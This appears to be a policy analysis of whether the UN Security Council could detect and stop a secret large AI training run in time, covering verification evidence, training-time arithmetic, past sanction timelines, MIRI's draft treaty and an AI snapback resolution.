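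France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The heads of the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the members, as did Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio told them the dangers were "real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier AI and verify commitments. The Council has neither an incident register nor a verification system of this kind.

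The permanent members disagreed about what should follow:

- **United States:** Kratsios told the Council to concentrate on sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development.
- **China:** Ambassador Fu Cong called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through technological monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.
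- **United Kingdom:** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).
- **France:** Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot wanted common rules within the UN. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's purview.
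- **Russia:** Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on controls nationally and that international dialogue should proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

These statements don't establish how each country would vote on a particular training run. The United States objects to worldwide regulation, which a finding against one government would not create. In June 2026 a senior State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States might therefore support a finding against an adversary, but it would almost certainly veto one against an American company. China would probably do the same for a Chinese company.

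The Council's adopted texts are much more modest. In a presidential statement of October 2024, all fifteen members agreed to pay more systematic attention to scientific developments that affect peace and security. Efforts to have the Secretary-General report on the subject failed. In October 2026 the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on the use of digital technologies to abuse children in armed conflict (UA.News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution on digital threats to children in conflicts*). Although nobody defends such abuse, the talks took months, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad.

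On 24 November, in another Council debate, Guterres called for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). By December 2026 the Council had made no determination about AI development. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian-sponsored draft on the governance of non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)).

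### The evidence a suspected run would leave

Scher and Thiergart reviewed how governments could check compliance with an AI agreement. They assumed strong political support and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. The Council could not count on either when dealing with a secret training run. Their 2024 feasibility estimates are rough judgements based on published research and conversations with experts.

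Investigators looking for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be looking for a site with about 29,000 chips that draws roughly 40 megawatts. These figures assume that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, that training uses 40% of that capacity, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

| Evidence | Existence of a run | Size | Purpose | Closest earlier evidence |
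|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Only the means to carry one out | An upper limit | None | Iraq's unaccounted-for chemical bombs |
| Power use and satellite images | A working data centre | A rough upper limit for each site | Very little | Images of Iraqi depots and of Yongbyon |
| Intelligence | Possibly direct | Possibly, from documents | Possibly, from intercepted discussions | The American case against Iraq |
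| Whistleblowers | Direct, if they worked on it | Good, if they saw the records | Often the best source | Informants on Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories |
| Inspections | Strong, with full access | The most reliable | Partial | IAEA inspections in Iran |

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would first establish where the chips were, then make sure they stayed there. The time new chips took to respond to servers around the world could also confirm their location, though someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the response. Sales records are less useful once smugglers have resold the chips. If 29,000 chips are missing, they may be in a hidden data centre, scattered among small buyers or unaccounted for because of poor bookkeeping, and the accused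 government may be unable to prove which.

Satellite images can show a large building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Scher and Thiergart think power measurements would probably not distinguish the two reliably if a well-resourced state was trying to hide a training run. Verifiers might do better if the operator let them see its code for a while, so they could learn the power pattern of each task, but an operator with a secret run would have a strong reason to refuse. Blix objected that the activity in photographs of an Iraqi depot could have been routine, and the same objection would apply to most data centres.

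Secret intelligence could reveal what officials intended, but other Council members would again have to trust the government that supplied it. Investigators would also need to connect the training to a state. A company can rent chips in another country, and officials there may not know what it is training. Russia raised a similar problem with cyberattacks in 2024, arguing that until states can reliably identify who is responsible, Council debates may become an "exchange of unsubstantiated allegations".

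Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim. An engineer may know what data a model was being trained on, which safeguards the team removed and who ordered the work. Such a witness may also lie, as Curveball did about Iraq. The Iranian opposition group that exposed Natanz in 2002 was more useful to the Council because inspectors could visit the site and check its claim.

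Inspectors could start with existing technology, counting chips and installing cameras. To find out what the chips had done, they could use compute accounting, in which the operator records every task and inspectors verify enough of the record to rule out a large hidden run. In the example above, 29,000 chips provide 2.9 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors can verify all but 100,000 of those chip-days, the unverified remainder could have performed only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below 10²⁶.

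The record is hard to verify. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the tasks, but they would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Secure devices attached to the chips could help, and one design might be ready in under two years. Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

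Even full access would give only partial evidence of purpose. Inspectors could test whether a finished model can help someone make a weapon, but the testing methods are immature, and a positive result would not prove that the developer intended that use. The evidence may also disappear sooner than in nuclear inspections. Uranium particles can stay on a building's walls for years, but an AI operator can erase its records and copy the weights to another country before inspectors arrive.

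### Why there is no equivalent of a seismic signal

Foreign instruments can detect a nuclear test because it releases its energy almost at once, in a pattern that few other events produce. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat for weeks or months, as any busy data centre does. Foreign instruments detect nothing about the computation itself that would distinguish it from other work.

Developers can also divide a training run among several sites, whereas dividing an explosion would weaken it. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Six groups of that size would be enough for the run in the example.

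A nuclear test also demonstrates the weapon, whereas a trained model's abilities are not demonstrated until someone tries it. The first sign outside the project might be a public release or a cyberattack. An attack could show that somebody had a very capable model, but not who had trained it or where. North Korea announced its tests, but a government breaking a training limit would usually prefer to stay silent. It could say that its data centre was serving ordinary customers, and a permanent member that wanted to protect it could accept that explanation without contradicting any measurement.

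## Whether the Council could act in time against a training run

A training run can finish before the Security Council votes on it, even if no member doubts the evidence. The time the Council has to act depends mainly on how many operations the run needs and how many chips it uses.

### How long a run takes

Let C be the number of operations in the run, N the number of chips, s the number of operations each chip can perform in a second, and u the share of that speed that training actually uses. The run then takes

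T = C / (N × s × u).

If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3 days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. With 100,000 chips, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days.

The assumed speed is that of Nvidia's H100 chip, which is 989 trillion operations a second according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI that would far surpass people. Newer chips are faster, so a developer needs fewer of them for the same run.

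A hundred thousand chips is a large number for most countries but a small part of the world's stock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 1.12 million of them attributed to China. A one-gigawatt data centre could hold roughly 700,000 to a million H100s, depending on how much power the cooling needs, and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three or four days. A developer with a million chips would probably attempt a larger training run, and 10²⁷ FLOP would again take about a month.

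Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that now takes 29 days to train on 100,000 chips would take about 10 days on the same chips a year later.

The Council would have more time if governments noticed a data centre while it was being built. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt site is 12 months. But an unfinished building is even weaker evidence of a prohibited run than a working data centre.

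### How long the Council has taken

The table lists the time from the first formal accusation, or from the event itself, to the adoption of binding sanctions. Its last column shows how many operations 100,000 chips could complete in that time.

| Case | Start | End | Days | Operations by 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 2 August 1990: Iraq invades | 6 August 1990: resolution 661 | 4 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
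| North Korea | 9 October 2006: first nuclear test | 14 October 2006: resolution 1718 | 5 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Libya | 27 November 1991: British and American demands | 31 March 1992: resolution 748 | 125 | 4.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Iran | 24 September 2005: IAEA Board finds non-compliance | 23 December 2006: resolution 1737 | 455 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

These intervals leave out the earlier investigations, which took about three years in both the Libyan and the Iranian case. They also depend on the start date. The Iranian interval falls to 322 days if counted from the IAEA's referral in February 2006. Sanctions can also take effect some time after the vote. Those on Libya came into force 15 days after the Council adopted them.

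The Council acted quickly when the facts were already clear, as when Iraqi troops were in Kuwait and when North Korea had announced its test. At that speed, it could act before 100,000 chips reached 10²⁶ FLOP if it learned of the run early. A suspected run is more like the Libyan and Iranian cases, and in 125 days the same chips could finish four runs of that size. An open refusal to admit inspectors might bring a faster decision, since nobody would have to prove the refusal.

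The Council might have longer to act if the danger came from the lead a country gained through secret work, rather than from a single run. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes two years into the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because both countries have kept adding chips and can do the same research faster. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months if it resumes at the start.

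Those 4.4 months are about 134 days, barely longer than the Council took to act on Libya and far less than it took to act on Iran. The figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. They also concern a different response. In the model, a government responds to cheating by restarting its own AI development, which doesn't require a Council vote.

In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months, because each side must watch the other more closely when it has less time to respond. Halving those costs extends this to 31.8 months. A slow Council would therefore give governments little reason to stay in such an agreement unless they could respond faster themselves.

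### What an order could do to chips already in place

Sanctions under Article 41 mostly restrict what crosses a country's borders. The Council can ban the sale of chips to a country, freeze its assets and cut its communications, but chips that are already running need little from abroad. A determined government can usually provide the electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts they need for the few weeks a run takes.

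The Council could also use Article 40 to order the government to halt the run. If the government obeyed, the chips would stop at once, and inspectors would then have to check that they stayed idle. If it refused, the order would mainly give the Council a clear act of defiance to cite when imposing sanctions.

A training run is easier to stop if the company rents its chips from a data centre abroad, because Article 25 would oblige the host government to carry out the Council's decision. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. A cooperative host could therefore end the run within hours, even if the suspect's own government objected.

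An embargo does more against later runs, but its effect is still limited. The same 100,000 chips can begin another run the day after the first one ends, and better algorithms would make the next model more capable even without new hardware. The embargo mainly stops a country from building a larger cluster, so it matters most to a country with few chips. A state with 10,000 chips that cannot buy another 90,000 would need 290 days for a run that would otherwise take 29.

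Such an embargo would need only a few suppliers to cooperate. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all the advanced processors. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it would have to apply the embargo voluntarily. Scher and colleagues suggest as a precedent Taiwan's acceptance of IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

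### The same run in three countries

If intelligence agencies reported a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips on the day it started, the Council's options would depend on the country involved.

| Suspect | What could pass | Effect on the current run | Effect on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent member | A debate; possibly an investigation | None unless its government agrees to stop | None from the Council |
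| A state that a permanent member protects | A statement, or sanctions its protector accepts | None unless the state gives way | Depends on whether the protector enforces an embargo |
| A state without a protector | An order to halt, inspections, a chip embargo and financial sanctions | Stops it only if the state obeys or the chips are abroad | Limits it to chips the state already has or can smuggle in |

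The United States or China could veto a finding against itself, an order to halt and any sanctions, but it could not veto a meeting or stop the other members from taking the matter to the General Assembly, which could only recommend measures. The other members might also propose an investigation under Article 34. Even if the suspected state abstained from that vote, as a party to a dispute should, it could still keep investigators out of its data centres until the run ended after 29 days.

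Direct contact between the United States and China would probably be quicker than going through the Council. Before their presidents met in September 2026, the two governments discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. One government could use such a channel to ask the other about a suspicious data centre the same day, although it could not force an answer.

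If the run were in North Korea or Iran, much would depend on China and Russia. A state that protects another on the Council sometimes changes its position, as China did when North Korea ignored the Council's warning and tested a bomb in 2006. But after North Korea's fifth test, Council members bargained for 82 days, long enough for 100,000 chips to complete nearly three runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A protecting state can also weaken an embargo by continuing to sell chips.

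A protector may still be the country best placed to stop the run. If it supplies the chips, the engineers or the electricity, it can privately threaten to withdraw them without waiting for a resolution. It also has a motive, because a model its ally could not control might harm the protector too.

Against a state that no permanent member would protect with a veto, the Council could pass all its sanctions within days, as it did against Iraq in August 1990. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait under the embargo until a military coalition drove it out, and Libya and Iran held out against sanctions for years. A government determined to finish a 29-day training run would probably not give in sooner.

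Few states without a protector are likely to own 100,000 chips, though. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 290 days, and even a decision as slow as the one on Libya would leave 165 days for sanctions and bargaining to work. The Council therefore has the best chance of acting in time against a state with few chips and no protector, which is also the state least likely to train the most capable models. In the other cases, rivals may use force without the Council's approval. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) predicts this danger if states think the first superintelligent system will give its owner a decisive military advantage.

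### The timetable in MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Clusters outside monitored facilities could have no more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a violator would have to hide a much larger one.

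A party that suspects another of cheating would notify that state, the treaty's executive council and the head of its technical body. The accused state would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a similar reply, and the drafters think even five may be too long for AI.

If the answer did not settle the matter, the complaining party could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours of the executive council's call. During those hours, other parties could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

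Inspectors could arrive about six days after the complaint if the executive council decided at once, but the draft sets no deadline for that decision. In six days, 10,000 hidden chips could complete 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the legal limit. A party with credible information could save most of that time by requesting an inspection without first waiting for clarification.

The treaty would also reduce what the complaining party had to prove. It would treat any unauthorised AI development that broke its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an innocent purpose would be no defence. Inspectors would still have to find the chips and establish what had been run on them.

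The draft's weak point is its executive council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. The council would approve inspections by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own data centres or an ally's. The draft therefore has the same main problem as the Security Council, with two vetoes instead of five. Russia, Britain and France would have no vote on inspections unless they joined the executive council.

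To limit the damage, the draft would have the United States and China each run an independent verification effort, and would require the technical body to give both of them all its information, unfiltered. This would make it harder for either side to hide a violation from the other, but it would not secure access to a building that the owner's government wanted to keep closed.

The draft lists an appeal to the Security Council, along with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, among the steps that parties should normally take before stronger action. It makes an exception for emergencies and time-sensitive situations. A training run that could finish within days would qualify, so the parties might bypass the Council. A slower project, such as building a secret data centre, would leave time for an appeal.

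### A standing resolution with an AI snapback

The Council could save time by agreeing on its response before anyone is accused. It would adopt a Chapter VII resolution listing measures to take effect after a formal notice, unless the Council voted to stop them. No veto could then block the measures, as with the snapback on Iran.

The Iranian timetable would be too slow for AI, because its 30-day notice period would be just long enough for 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. In an AI version, a temporary halt and an inspection would have to start at once, and the Council would vote afterwards on whether to end them. MIRI's draft takes this approach on a small scale. The head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it.

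Letting more states give notice would make the procedure faster but easier to abuse. If any state could give notice, a government could use the procedure to interrupt a foreign competitor's work. If the executive council in MIRI's draft had to agree, the United States and China would each regain the veto that the snapback was meant to avoid. One compromise would be to require notice from three states in different regions, with a written report from the treaty's technical staff. A yearly limit on notices would also discourage harassment, and the draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country.

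The evidence should concern facts that inspectors can check quickly, such as a refusal to open a site within 24 hours or the discovery of an undeclared cluster above the legal size. A prediction that the finished model would be dangerous would be weak evidence, since no inspection could settle it in a few days. Xinhua reports that Guterres told the Council in November that the UN's scientific panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence to work from. But the panel assesses research and does not inspect data centres, so it could not supply this kind of proof.

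A mistaken halt would do limited harm. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so 100,000 would be worth roughly 3 billion dollars. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for 30 days wastes about 50 million dollars of that value. Lost business could cost the owner much more, but the harm would still be small compared with that of a long embargo on a whole country. The resolution could therefore allow a halt on the basis of a credible report, but require an inspector's finding or a refusal of access before any trade sanctions.

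An AI snapback would also be open to a legal challenge that the Iranian one was not. The Iranian snapback restored sanctions that the Council had already imposed on a named state, whereas an AI snapback would impose them for the first time on a state nobody had yet accused. Article 39 gives the Council the power to determine that a threat to the peace exists, so a sanctioned government could argue that three states and a technical body had no right to do so. Sponsors could answer that the Council had made the determination in advance, by declaring that any unauthorised run above the limit, combined with a refusal of inspection, threatened the peace. The notice would then only report that these conditions existed. That answer is stronger when the refusal is undisputed than when the state contests a claim about what the chips had been doing.

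A resolution of this kind would not switch off a machine unless the snapback were built into the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, and hardware that shuts down clusters above a set size. It notes that some mechanisms requiring hardware changes are not ready for use. MIRI's draft mentions a version of licensing in which several countries must keep approving each licence. If one of them withheld approval, the chip would stop when its licence ran out. With seven-day licences, 100,000 chips could complete at most 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after a refusal.

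Governments would have to trust the hardware locks on AI chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that a bloc designing the security processor for another bloc's chips might hide flaws in the processor that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They suggest fitting each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This could work for new chips, but a violator would choose from the millions already in use, which have no such processor.

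The permanent members have several reasons to refuse a snapback of either kind. In 2015 they knew the target would be Iran, whereas an AI snapback could be used against any of them. The United States and China have the most to lose because the leading developers are theirs. Kratsios of the White House told the Council in September 2026 that international dialogue must not "drift towards global governance" (News, *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). China called for shared global governance at the same meeting (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), but that does not mean it would let other states halt work in its data centres. China and Russia still deny that the Iranian snapback took effect, and they are unlikely to want another.

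A resolution that exempted the permanent members would have a better chance of passing. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years, so both would benefit from being able to stop other countries. But the exemption would cover most of the companies capable of the largest training runs. The resolution would also need votes from at least four elected members, which would have to accept restrictions that the permanent members had avoided.
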